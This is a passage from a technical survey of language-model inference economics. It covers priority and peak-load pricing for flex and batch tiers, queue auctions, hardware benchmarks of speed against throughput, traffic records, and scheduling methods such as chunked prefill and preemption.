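The length of an answer is unknown until the model finishes it. If a scheduler knew the lengths, it could serve the request with the least remaining work first, which at 95% load would cut the average time from 20 service times to 5.5. Mitzenmacher and Shahout report that even crude predictions of length bring it down to 8.3. When a few jobs are very long, guessing only whether each request is short or long, and allowing interruptions, lowers the average from 58 to 9.8. Marking a long job as short does the most damage because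 it delays many other jobs, while the opposite mistake delays only the mislabeled one.

The formulas also assume a steady average rate, but real traffic surges. If urgent load on the example machine jumps from 60% to 90% for an hour, patient work gets only 10% of the machine instead of the 35% it needs, and a quarter of a machine-hour of work piles up. After the surge, only 5% of the machine is spare, so clearing the backlog takes five hours. A batch tier with a 24-hour limit can absorb that delay, but a queue of urgent requests could not. For a large provider, surges and the daily rise and fall of traffic are probably a stronger reason for spare capacity than random arrivals.

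### Capacity bought for the peak

Power companies, hotels and telephone networks have long had the same difficulty, and economists call their answer *peak-load pricing*. The textbook account, *Peak-load Pricing*, credits the French economist Marcel Boiteux and starts from a firm that sells in two periods:

profit = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − β × max(q₁, q₂) − mc × (q₁ + q₂)

Here p and q are the price and the quantity sold in each period, β is the cost per unit of capacity, and mc is the running cost per unit sold. The firm pays once for enough capacity to serve the busier period and uses it in both.

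If the busy period stays busier even when its customers pay the whole capacity cost, they should pay all of it, and customers in the other period should pay only the running cost. If that would make the other period busier, the two prices should be set so that both periods sell the same amount and the two groups together cover the capacity cost.

A model provider bases its number of chips on urgent traffic. Requests that can wait use chips the provider has already paid for, so it gains from any price above the running cost, which is mostly the extra electricity. Google's *Flex inference* describes the company's cheap tier as running on off-peak, "sheddable" capacity, meaning capacity that Google can take back.

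*A contribution to peak load pricing* reviews some economists' complaint that the result seems unfair to peak users, because off-peak users get their supply from capacity that peak users bought. It also reports that the traditional conclusion holds only when all the plant is of the same kind, which matters for a provider that runs several generations of chips.

### Whether this justifies half price

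The usual discount for flex and batch work is 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of capacity costs 10 and running it costs 1. In the first form of the solution, urgent buyers pay 11 and patient buyers pay 1, a discount of 91%. The same rule would give 50% only if running costs were as large as capacity costs, which is unlikely for chips that cost about the same per hour whether busy or idle.

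In the second form, patient demand is large enough to fill the quiet hours. Prices of 8 and 4, a 50% discount, would then cover all costs, with patient buyers paying 3 of the 10 units of capacity cost. The theory doesn't imply that 50% is the right discount in general. Half price easily covers the cost of filler work, and the theory supports a deeper discount for a provider with idle chips every night.

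One reason not to cut deeper is that standard-tier buyers can switch to the cheaper tier. The textbook model assumes that demand in one period doesn't depend on the price in the other, which, according to the textbook, is often unrealistic. If a standard token sells for 10 and costs 1 to run, a half-price token adds 4 in profit if it is a new sale but loses 5 if it replaces a standard one. The provider therefore needs 1.25 new tokens to break even on each one that moves. At 80% off, the gain falls to 1 and the loss rises to 8, so it needs eight. Moving tokens out of the peak recovers part of the loss because the provider can buy fewer chips.

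A fixed discount also suits an hourly changing load badly, because half price is too high when the chips are idle and too low when they are full. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) notes that list prices don't change with load and that batch tiers ration access by rate limits and queues. It mentions one provider that has charged less in off-peak hours, and resale markets where capacity sells for well below list price. Those resale prices suggest that spare capacity is worth less than providers charge, although resellers may have other reasons to sell cheaply.

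Work that can wait can be cheaper to serve even on machines bought for it, because the provider can run larger batches. In Erdil's long-prompt example, raising the batch from 7 requests to 100 cuts the chip cost per token by 46%. A provider whose standard tier ran in batches of about 7 could nearly cover the discount with this saving alone.

### Prices that make buyers reveal their urgency

A provider can't see which requests are urgent, and if priority were free, everybody would ask for it. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, solved this problem for several classes of users, each with its own cost of delay, average service time and demand. They derived prices that lead users, each deciding for themselves, to submit the number of requests and choose the priorities that maximise the value of the whole system. Such prices are called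 *incentive-compatible*.

The principle is to charge each request for the delay it causes others. In the 60/35 example, one more patient request adds 350 service times of waiting, spread over the other patient requests. One more urgent request adds 3.75 for the other urgent requests and about 394 for the patient ones. Suppose waiting for one service time costs a patient buyer 1 unit of money and an urgent buyer 100. The price is then 350 for a patient request and 769 for an urgent one, a difference of 419. Priority saves a buyer 47.5 service times, which are worth 4,750 to the urgent buyer and 47.5 to the patient one. Only the urgent buyer pays the extra 419, so the provider can tell from buyers' choices which requests are urgent, which it could not observe directly.

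The discount for waiting in this example is 54%, close to the usual figure, but it depends on how much more urgent one buyer's work is than the other's. It falls to 19% if delay costs the urgent buyer only ten times as much as the patient one, and rises to 92% at a thousand times. The price also rises steeply with load, which a fixed price list can't reflect.

Customers may pay for priority even when they all have the same waiting costs. Haviv and Winter (2020), in *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue*, constructed a scheme that offers each such customer premium status at a randomly drawn fee, and all of them buy it. Because everyone then has premium status, the fees bring in revenue without speeding up the queue as a whole. Sales of a fast tier are therefore weak evidence that its buyers differ in urgency.

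### Menus for language models

The best-known economic model of language model pricing, from Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), does not include waiting time. It has a single seller whose buyers differ in how much they value accurate answers and in how many tasks they have. More tokens give better answers, with diminishing returns. The seller's most profitable menu consists of *two-part tariffs*, each a fixed fee plus a price per token, with higher markups for heavier users. In the later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), buyers commit to a budget and spend it on different classes of token, each priced at what it costs to produce. This explains subscriptions and spending commitments, but not why the same token has two prices depending on when it arrives.

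McDougall and Sankaralingam criticise this omission and let buyers differ in time preference as well. They prove that if a faster machine benefits impatient buyers more than patient ones, suitable prices lead each group to choose the tier meant for it. The condition held in 83% of 105 settings based on measured timings of H100 and B200 chips, and in 96% of those with realistic valuations. Two tiers earned 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier when the hardware cost was a large share of a request's value. When requests were worth far more than the hardware cost, one fast tier was enough. The study calculated these profits without observing actual buyers, and its model leaves out queues.

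When a model spends more reasoning effort on one customer's request, other customers wait longer. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. In this model, the default changes how much reasoning users get only if they value not having to adjust it.

Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026), in *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, let the provider choose both effort and priority for each customer. When there are two types of customer and most are patient, the best plan can be to give the patient ones short answers and serve them first. No price menu can achieve this, because impatient customers would choose the faster option. In a calculation based on coding trials of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, this limit reduced the total benefit to customers by up to 53.4%. The limit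 disappears when customers vary continuously in urgency and the provider can adjust the effort for each.

Elmachtoub and colleagues also cite studies in which a seller earns more by deliberately delaying patient customers, so that impatient ones don't choose the cheap option. A slow tier may therefore be slower than the hardware requires, and a buyer can't tell this from the price.

### Auctioning places in the queue

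Two or three service tiers describe urgency only coarsely. In 1967, Kleinrock proposed letting customers bid for their place in a queue, and *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. Each user states how much they value moving a request from the back of the waiting group to the front. Users pay according to the loss their bids impose on other users, which makes an honest bid the best strategy in any single auction. An interactive request can then outbid a background job by an amount that reflects its urgency to the user, and the provider does not have to choose a number of tiers.

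Sorting requests by bid can break prompt-cache reuse. If unrelated higher bids come between requests with the same beginning, the server may have to delete their shared cache to make room and then run prefill on that text again. Harris and colleagues measured this effect on one H100 with 1,024 waiting requests and room for only 23,000 tokens of cache. Compared with an order that kept requests with the same beginning together, sorting purely by bid made the average time to first token 2.4 times as long for recorded coding-agent sessions and 12 times as long for branching reasoning tasks over long articles.

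Their remedy is to auction groups of requests instead of single requests. The server arranges the waiting requests in a tree, where requests in the same branch share a beginning. It serves the branches in order of average bid, finishing each one before starting the next. Compared with a cache-friendly order that ignored bids, the grouped auction kept cache reuse and waiting times the same and raised the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% when bids were independent, and by up to 100% when requests sharing a beginning had similar bids. It achieved about 80% of the value of sorting purely by bid.

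The 80% figure makes grouping look worse than it is, because Harris and colleagues measure value by each request's rank in the queue, not by seconds. Pure bid-sorting therefore gets full credit for putting the highest bidder first even when everyone waits twelve times as long. But when all the shared text fitted in memory, bid-sorting caused no extra delay, and grouping gave up a fifth of the value without any benefit. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much cache a provider can keep. The bids were also computer-generated and assumed to be honest. When the experiment gave users limited budgets and software that adjusted their bids over time, the total value fell by about 10%.

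## Hardware benchmarks of speed against total output

The cost models of Erdil and Pope predict that a provider can increase output speed by giving up throughput. Benchmarks measure how much throughput real machines lose as output speed rises. One of the largest public benchmarks is InferenceX, which the research firm SemiAnalysis runs on about 1,000 chips. Patel and colleagues described its second version in February 2026.

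### How a frontier benchmark works

Testers choose one model, one kind of machine and one request size, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. They keep a fixed number of requests in progress and record each user's output speed and the machine's throughput. Then they raise the number and measure again. They also try different ways of dividing the model among the chips, with and without disaggregation and speculative decoding.

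Each run gives one point on a chart of output speed against throughput per chip. The testers discard any point that another setting beats on both axes, and the remaining points form the measured frontier. Dividing the machine's hourly cost by its throughput gives dollars per million tokens. Dividing throughput by power gives tokens per second per megawatt, which matters to a provider that can't get more electricity.

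The best way to distribute experts across chips changes along the curve. Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, an open model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3, on a server with eight B200 chips. In batches of up to 16 requests, splitting every expert across all eight chips worked best, because a small batch uses few experts and some chips would otherwise have been idle. From about 32 requests, giving each chip its own whole experts worked better. At that batch size, about 50% to 60% of the experts in each layer were in use. Erdil's formula, which assumes that tokens are sent to experts at random, predicts 64%, so real tokens are probably sent to some experts more often than others.

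Fast links between chips matter less as the speed per user rises. At 60 tokens per second per user, a chip in a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage had almost disappeared, and tokens from the rack cost more. Small batches fit on eight chips and require little data to be sent between them, as Choi and colleagues also found.

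Newer chips have their largest advantage over older ones at high speed. Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s at 40 tokens per second, and up to 65 times as many at 116. Part of the gap arises because the Blackwell chips could use 4-bit numbers, while the H100s used 8-bit ones. Most of the rest arises because the H100s were running close to their top speed, where their throughput falls sharply. Sellers can therefore report a larger multiple by choosing a speed that the older chip can barely reach.

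### The economics of Claude's fast mode

Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues argued that smaller batches on the same chips would be enough, without the new hardware some users had guessed it used. On B200s, DeepSeek-R1 cost about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second and about $4 at 125. This is close to Anthropic's offer, with 2.5 times the speed for about seven times the cost.

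The match shows that Anthropic did not need new chips, but it doesn't show Anthropic's costs, because Opus is a different model and Claude Code runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. The ratio also depends heavily on software. On a rack of newer Blackwell chips at 150 tokens per second, Patel and colleagues cut the cost of DeepSeek-R1 from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens by turning on speculative decoding. The saving is smaller at large batch sizes, where the chips have less spare computing capacity to check drafted tokens. With good speculative decoding, a provider's cost for fast tokens may therefore be much less than seven times its standard cost, and the provider could keep the difference as profit.

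Speed can also save a customer money if expensive equipment sits idle while the model runs. Patel and colleagues imagine a coding agent whose tools run on a rack costing $3.3 million. If the model were 2.5 times slower, the customer would need 2.5 times as many racks, at an extra cost of nearly $5 million. This assumes that the racks spend practically all their time waiting for the model, and few agents keep equipment idle for that long.

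A provider can also move along its frontier without changing its prices. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Standard Opus 4.6 ran at about 40 tokens per second in Claude Code. Fast mode had slowed from more than 100 tokens per second to about 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed, but still cost six times as much. The data don't show why it slowed, though larger batches would have this effect.

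### TileRT and the fast end of the GPU curve

*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) covers one configuration over a wider range of speeds. Raising output speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced throughput per GPU from about 5,900 to 200, so each token took about 30 times as much GPU time. On average, each doubling of speed divided throughput by about 2.7. At that rate, a speedup of 2.5 would multiply the cost by 3.8, about half the increase in the DeepSeek-R1 example. A ratio from one machine or one part of the curve is therefore a poor guide to another.

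At the fast end, GPUs run far below the speed their memory allows. GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, must read about 21 GB per token at 4-bit precision. Eight B200s can read 64 TB per second, enough for about 3,000 tokens per second, but the best conventional result for the GLM-5 series was 256 tokens per second.

Most of the missing speed is lost to fixed delays. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel has to start, synchronise and finish, and it writes intermediate results to memory for the next one to read. In a large batch these delays are short compared with the computation, but with a single request they take up much of each step.

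TileRT, a serving program for Nvidia GPUs, replaces the kernels with one persistent program. Engineers compile the whole decode phase in advance, and the host computer launches it once. The program then stays on the GPU, where some threads fetch data while others calculate or exchange results with neighbouring chips. Intermediate results pass through fast on-chip memory. For GLM-5.1, one of the eight GPUs only works out which earlier tokens matter for the next token, and the other seven do the rest of the attention calculation.

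The table gives the highest output speeds that Shan and colleagues report, in tokens per second for one user.

| Tokens in / out | TileRT, 8-bit | Best conventional program, 8-bit | Best conventional program, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 494 | 136 | 256 |
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 340 | 114 | 181 |

TileRT's speed reduces total output because eight GPUs decode only one request at a time, while separate GPUs handle prefill. At 340 tokens per second, each decode GPU produces about 42 output tokens per second. Counting prompt tokens as well, TileRT processed 160 tokens per second per GPU. A 72-chip rack serving 12 requests processed 240 per GPU, and its users received 154 tokens per second each. TileRT was 2.2 times as fast, with a third less throughput. The loss would be larger compared with a rack serving ordinary traffic, which would run in far larger batches, because the rack in this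 test was already near the low-throughput end of its curve. SemiAnalysis advises comparing TileRT with other programs at the same output speed. At equal cost per output token, TileRT is up to twice as fast.

Serving one request at a time also creates the single-machine queue described in the previous section. If a TileRT server were busy half the time, random arrivals would double the average time a request spends there, cancelling a twofold gain in speed. A provider can avoid this by pooling many servers or leaving them idle most of the time.

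The gain also likely depends on the model and the number of chips. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) describes a similar resident program that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on one GPU. It took 6.80 ms per token, only 3% faster than the 6.99 ms of the ordinary server vLLM. The small gain is probably largely because a single GPU has no exchanges with other chips to speed up.

### Chips with on-chip memory

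GPUs keep a model's weights in memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras and Groq instead use SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM that it can read at 21,000 TB per second. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* compares this with the H100, which has nearly twice the memory but about one six-thousandth of the bandwidth. Reading the weights on a wafer takes almost no time, and keeping more of the work on one chip avoids many of the transfers between chips that delay GPUs.

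The Groq 3 chip, which Nvidia now sells, has only 500 MB of SRAM, so Nvidia connects 256 of them in a rack called the LPX, with 128 GB in total. Nvidia says a compiler schedules the clock cycle on which each piece of data will travel. The chips therefore don't have to coordinate each transfer, which shortens the fixed delays that limit the speed of GPUs.

Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with prompts of 100,000 tokens. The longer prompts did not slow it down, as the speed with prompts of 10,000 tokens was 3,382. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that the rack's result, about four times the nearest rival's, came from a private system before release, while the rivals were live services with customers. Gemma is also a small model, and for a model with two trillion weights Nvidia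 has published only a projection, in which Rubin GPUs (the generation after Blackwell) work alongside the LPX rack.

On-chip memory holds little data. A recent Blackwell GPU has 288 GB of memory, 6.5 times as much as a Cerebras wafer. Adding wafers helps less than adding GPUs because a wafer exchanges only 150 GB per second with other hardware, a sixth of what a GPU in a linked rack can send. Xie and colleagues estimated in May that the parts for one Cerebras CS-3 system cost $450,000, including a server that stores KV caches. Each wafer draws about 25 kW and needs cooling water at about 21°C, whereas Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C.

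The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed and still has 44 GB of memory. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that a provider needs about 20 systems to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, with prompts of up to a million tokens. Serving 256 requests at once takes about 40 systems, more than $20 million of equipment and a megawatt of power. Because KV caches take up so much memory, Xie and colleagues expect Cerebras customers to limit prompts to about 256,000 tokens.

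One set of estimates puts the CS-4 at about 4,000 tokens per second per user on leading models and the CS-3 at 2,000, against a realistic 100 for Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI promises at most 750 for its ultrafast tier, which runs on Cerebras chips. The GPU estimate is low for a comparison of top speeds, since TileRT had already reached 340 on a large model. Cerebras advertises 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but at most 30 times the speed of GPUs. Once memory is this fast, other delays limit the speed, such as the two to three microseconds that data takes to travel between wafers.

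Nvidia's case for the LPX relies on a free tier and tiers priced at $3, $6, $45 and $150 per million tokens. Nvidia projects that adding LPX racks to its Rubin racks will bring up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt and ten times the revenue per watt. These are the seller's own projections, and the revenue figure multiplies projected throughput by prices that Nvidia assumed, so it holds only if enough customers pay them. The tiers also differ in model and prompt length. The free tier runs a model with 235 billion weights and 32,000 stored tokens, while the two highest tiers run one with two trillion weights and 400,000 stored tokens. Only those two share both a model and a prompt length, so only the step from $45 to $150 shows the price of speed alone.

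### Flexible GPUs or dedicated chips

Shan and colleagues think that most providers should build their fast tier from GPUs. A provider can use software to move a GPU between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode as demand changes during the day. With dedicated chips, it fixes the size of its fast tier when it places the order, and changing the mix takes months of physical work. If it misjudges demand, it either leaves expensive machines idle or turns away its highest-paying customers. Demand has already shifted more than once, as reasoning models needed more decode and then coding agents, which reuse most of their prompts, needed less prefill. Xiaomi and Z.ai have both used TileRT to sell fast versions of their models without buying a new kind of chip.

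The argument for dedicated chips is that software can bring a GPU closer to the speed limit set by its memory but cannot raise that limit, so a provider that wants thousands of tokens per second on a large model needs different hardware. TileRT is also less flexible than the GPUs it runs on. In August it supported only the GLM-5 series and DeepSeek-V3.2, and engineers have to redo much of the work for each new model design. GLM-5.1 was a generation old when the results came out. Dedicated chips have the same difficulty because they also need elaborate compilers.

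Makers of dedicated chips try to compensate for their chips' small memory by pairing their machines with GPUs or similar chips. The GPUs can run prefill, or hold the KV caches and calculate attention while the fast chips do the rest of each decode step. Xie, Shan and Chu warn that this again fixes the ratio between two kinds of machine at purchase. OpenAI has accepted that risk by contracting for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity by 2028.

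The length of answers gives some idea of how many customers will pay for speeds that GPUs can't reach. The median Claude Code call in Zhu and colleagues' records wrote 214 tokens. Decoding them takes 0.6 seconds at TileRT's 340 tokens per second and 0.05 seconds at a wafer's 4,000, so the wafer would save about half a second on a call that also has to wait for its first token and its tools. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning would finish in 2.5 seconds instead of 29, which a waiting user would certainly notice. Dedicated chips therefore make most sense for long answers that somebody is waiting for, since a fast tier on GPUs already removes most of the decoding time from short agent calls.

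### Replaying coding agents

The original InferenceX tests send random text, so no two prompts share a beginning, and they run with the prompt cache off. They test chips well but poorly represent agents, which send the same long beginning repeatedly. Two newer benchmarks replay the work of coding agents.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replays 393 Claude Code sessions recorded by SemiAnalysis staff. The median call had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the median pause before the next call was 3.8 seconds. To protect privacy, the benchmark replaces the text with synthetic code but repeats it wherever the original repeated, so the server can reuse as much cache as in the real session. It also keeps the order and timing of calls, including those of helper agents.

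In each run, the testers start every session at a random point between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, so that the caches are already warm, and then measure for an hour. They raise the number of simultaneous sessions to trace the frontier between speed and total output. They set the share of drafts accepted in speculative decoding to the rate measured on real coding tasks, because drafts of synthetic text are unusually easy or hard to get right, which would distort the results.

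Memory capacity mattered a great deal. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server running 384 simultaneous sessions had 91% of its prompt tokens already in GPU memory. A B200 server, which has less GPU memory, had 73% there with only 196 sessions and fetched nearly another 20% from the host computer's slower memory. The advantage of linked racks also became less reliable. On MiniMax M3, eight-chip servers gave more throughput per dollar than the racks, partly because the software that directs requests to the right cache had become a bottleneck.

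AgentX also shows that output speed alone is not enough to judge a system. One change to SGLang, an open-source serving program, made the server alternate more regularly between prefill and decode. Output throughput rose by 141% and the longest gaps between tokens shrank by 97%, but the median time to first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues think a service can barely be called live if this wait exceeds 5 to 10 seconds, so both versions would suit only background work. They are trying out a combined measure, output tokens divided by the total time of the call. A call that waits 5 seconds and then writes 444 tokens at 100 per second scores 47 tokens per second.

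Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed, divided by the power its chips draw. The agents solve problems in public code repositories over as many as 200 turns. Artificial Analysis keeps the test sessions private so that vendors can't tune for them. It allows cache reuse, speculative decoding and disaggregation, and checks that they don't reduce accuracy.

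For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the benchmark set three latency targets based on services already on the market.

| Output speed that at least 75% of requests must reach | Time to first token for 95% of requests |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | at most 10 s |
| 60 tokens/s | at most 5 s |
| 180 tokens/s | at most 3 s |

The software doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches between the last two numbers for the highest one that passes. In the June results, Blackwell chips served far more agents per megawatt than older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, and linked racks did better than single servers. The result for linked racks differs from the MiniMax M3 result in AgentX, but the tests used different models, AA-AgentPerf compared systems by power and AgentX by cost, and prompts in AA-AgentPerf averaged only about 27,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*,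 the benchmark's live page, has since switched to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Rankings in both benchmarks depend on who tuned the software. Nvidia configured its own Blackwell systems for AA-AgentPerf, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and AMD's MI355X and warned that these two might have more room to improve. In AgentX, an update to vLLM on 21 August put Nvidia's B200 ahead of the MI355X in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

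Sellers' claims about these tests need the same care. Nvidia reports that its Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a Blackwell rack on AgentX. The figure comes from Nvidia's own measurements, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed, and applies at 160 tokens per second, near the top of the Blackwell rack's speed range.

### The costs of closed models

Benchmarks of an open model can be used to roughly estimate a provider's profit. The cloud company Crusoe sold DeepSeek-R1 at 36 tokens per second for $5.40 per million output tokens. Assuming H200 chips and modern software, Patel and colleagues estimated that those tokens cost at most $2.96 to produce, which leaves a margin of 45%. The estimate also assumes that the machines are fully used. If they produced half as many tokens for the same hourly cost, the cost per million tokens would double to $5.91 and Crusoe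 would sell them at a loss. Prompt caching, which the benchmark left out, would lower the cost of real traffic.

Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Claude or GPT models because they can't run them on their own machines and don't know how many weights each token uses, how large the batches are, how many drafted tokens the model accepts or how full the machines run. SemiAnalysis uses Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models because it believes they are similar in size. But cost depends more on the number of weights used per token and the size of the KV cache than on the total number of weights, and two models of equal size can differ widely in both.

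SemiAnalysis had to estimate how many tokens the model processed in its recorded Claude Code sessions, because it could not see the model's reasoning text, Anthropic's tokeniser or the instructions that Anthropic's servers add to each request. AgentX can therefore compare machines on traffic much like Claude Code's, but it can't show what a Claude token costs Anthropic to produce.

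## Traffic records and trials of mixing urgent and patient work

The cost estimates in the previous section assume that machines stay busy, and Crusoe's estimated profit would become a loss at half load. Traffic records show how much capacity is idle between busy periods. Trials test whether patient requests can use that capacity without slowing urgent ones.

### How uneven demand is

Much of the public evidence comes from Microsoft's Azure cloud. *BurstGPT* (2024) released an early record of the Azure OpenAI service, and *JS$^2$* (2026) analyses a shorter Azure record of 8,819 requests over 57 minutes. In that shorter record, an average of 152 requests arrived per minute and 632 arrived in the busiest minute, about 4.2 times as many. A provider with just enough machines for the busiest minute would use about a quarter of them on average. Traffic is much steadier in a two-hour record from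 a service for Alibaba's Qwen models, which averages 359 requests a minute and peaks at 488.

These swings happen faster than a provider can add machines. Sun, Wang and Lai (2025) found in *HyGen* that Azure's request rate can change threefold within minutes. In *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, a Microsoft study, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025) reported that loading a model onto a machine takes about 10 minutes if its weights are already in the region and about two hours if they are not.

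*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the longest public record, which covers 6.12 billion requests in the year to April 2026. The paper calls the company behind the record CompanyX, but two of the researchers work at the inference company Chutes, and the dataset carries that name. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening (UTC), especially on weekdays, and lower overnight and at weekends. Arrivals were bursty for most models, and popular models were not reliably steadier than unpopular ones. Busy periods tended to persist, so a scheduler can't rely on a surge ending within seconds.

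The number of requests is a poor measure of workload. The average request in the Chutes record had about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) summarises an Azure record of coding services in which the average output was 23 tokens. For the same number of requests, Chutes would therefore need about 18 times as much decoding as the Azure services.

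Some studies measure idle capacity. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix used about 60% of its capacity on average, and that this pattern held across six months of records. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied rarely used models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It replayed a week of requests to 1,100 GPUs in a simulation that put a model to sleep after 60 seconds without a request and woke it in five seconds when the next one came. On average, the company could have lent out 417 of the GPUs, or 38%.

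That figure is an upper limit. It assumes that all copies of a model fall idle together, that there is always patient work to run, and that the models wake quickly. If each one needed four minutes to load from disk, less than 8% of the GPU time would be available. The idle periods are also awkward to use. Most of the idle time came in stretches of more than an hour, but the typical stretch lasted only 62 seconds, and the owner reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day.

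Chang and colleagues examined 24 hours of production records from three agent applications and found that sessions spent far more time idle, with their stored state retained, than running. A processor may therefore be idle but lack enough free memory for a patient request's KV cache.

### How much work can wait

Microsoft's records give the most direct estimate of the share of requests that can wait, because they separate urgent products from patient ones. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of requests to four models in three US regions in November 2024. Urgent requests, from products such as chatbots and coding tools, rose and fell with the working day. Patient requests, such as overnight document summaries due within 24 hours, arrived at a lower, steady rate all week. For a single day, the researchers report 1.4 million urgent requests and two different figures for patient ones, 0.2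 million and 0.4 million. Between an eighth and just over a fifth of that day's requests could therefore wait.

This counts only work that Microsoft's products already treated as patient, and a discount might persuade other users to wait too. In the Chutes record, about half of the repeat requests from one user to one model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, and about 80% within ten seconds. Nobody can type a request in 0.1 seconds, so software must have sent many of them. But software often works for somebody who is waiting. In the Microsoft office products that Arya and colleagues studied, a person triggers only the first model call of each turn, and the application makes the rest while that person waits.

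None of these records can settle the question, because they don't show when each user needed the answer. The main fields in the Chutes data give the user, model, times and token counts, but no deadline or service tier. Both Chutes and Microsoft leave out the text of the requests, so researchers can't judge urgency from the content. The one-hour and two-hour records are too short to show a daily cycle. Records of served requests also leave out work that customers never sent because of the price or a rate limit.

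Usage also changes within a year. At Chutes, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred, while prompts stayed about the same length. A provider that bought machines to suit its spring 2025 traffic would have had too much decode capacity the following spring.

### Scheduling methods

**Splitting prompts into chunks.** On a server with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, Shi and colleagues measured 6.1 seconds for the prefill of a 32,000-token prompt and 61.7 seconds for 128,000 tokens. Splitting such prompts into pieces, known as *chunked prefill*, lets other users keep receiving tokens. Each step has room for a limited number of tokens. The server first adds one for every request that is decoding, then fills the remaining space with a piece of the long prompt. If each step lasts 100 milliseconds and has room for 400 prompt tokens, the 32,000-token prompt takes 80 steps,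 or 8 seconds. The user who sent it waits about two seconds longer, but other users keep receiving ten tokens a second. Smaller chunks make those users' output smoother but delay the new user's first token.

Running prefill and decode on separate machines, called disaggregation, removes this conflict, but the server then has to send each KV cache over the network. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *xLLM Technical Report*, put the cache for 128,000 tokens at more than 40 GB. Sending that much would take about 0.8 seconds at 50 GB per second, Erdil's figure for links between H100 machines. A fixed division also leaves one group of machines idle whenever the mix of prompts and answers changes, as it did at Chutes. xLLM, the serving program of the Chinese retailer JD.com, therefore lets a machine switch between prefill and decode without restarting.

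**Latency targets for each class.** *PolyServe* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides urgent requests into several classes by how quickly each needs its tokens. All requests in a batch get their next token at the same time, so the batch must be small enough to meet the strictest request's limit. In one of the paper's examples, with 1,000-token prompts and 4,000-token answers, a limit of 40 milliseconds per token allows a batch of about 150 requests. Adding a single request with a 20-millisecond limit cuts the batch to about 50 and raises the machine time per token from 0.27 to 0.4 milliseconds, or about 1.5 times as much.

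PolyServe gives each class its own group of servers. When the slower group is full, its requests can use free places on the faster servers. Within a group, the router sends each request to the busiest server that can still meet the target, which leaves other servers nearly empty and easy to switch off. PolyServe also gives every token a deadline:

deadline for token i = limit for the first token + i × limit per token

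If the first token is due within 1 second and each later token within 30 milliseconds of the one before, the hundredth token is due after about 4 seconds. When the server is ahead of schedule on a request, it can pause that request briefly and work on others.

**Preemption.** Patient requests for the same model as the urgent ones can join the same batch, and the scheduler can leave them out of the next step. Requests for a different model have to take turns on the chip, so the scheduler needs a way to stop work that is already running. *ConServe* (2024) describes a system that can stop patient work after any layer of the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Valve* that waiting for a layer to finish can still cause a delay of hundreds of milliseconds during a 32,000-token prefill.

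Valve, which Tencent uses, cuts off the patient program's access to the GPU in less than a millisecond, and the GPU saves the unfinished calculation. Patient work restarts only after the urgent program has been idle for twice the longest gap between its decode steps. This pause keeps patient work from starting and stopping between the urgent program's tokens, so Valve interrupts patient work at most once for each urgent request.

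Shi and colleagues measured how long an interrupted request takes to get its KV cache back, either by moving the cache or by recomputing it. They tested a single request on their eight-GPU server.

| Length of text | Recomputing the cache | Copying it back from host memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.48 s | 0.012 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 6.1 s | 0.107 s |
| 128,000 tokens | 61.7 s | 0.445 s |

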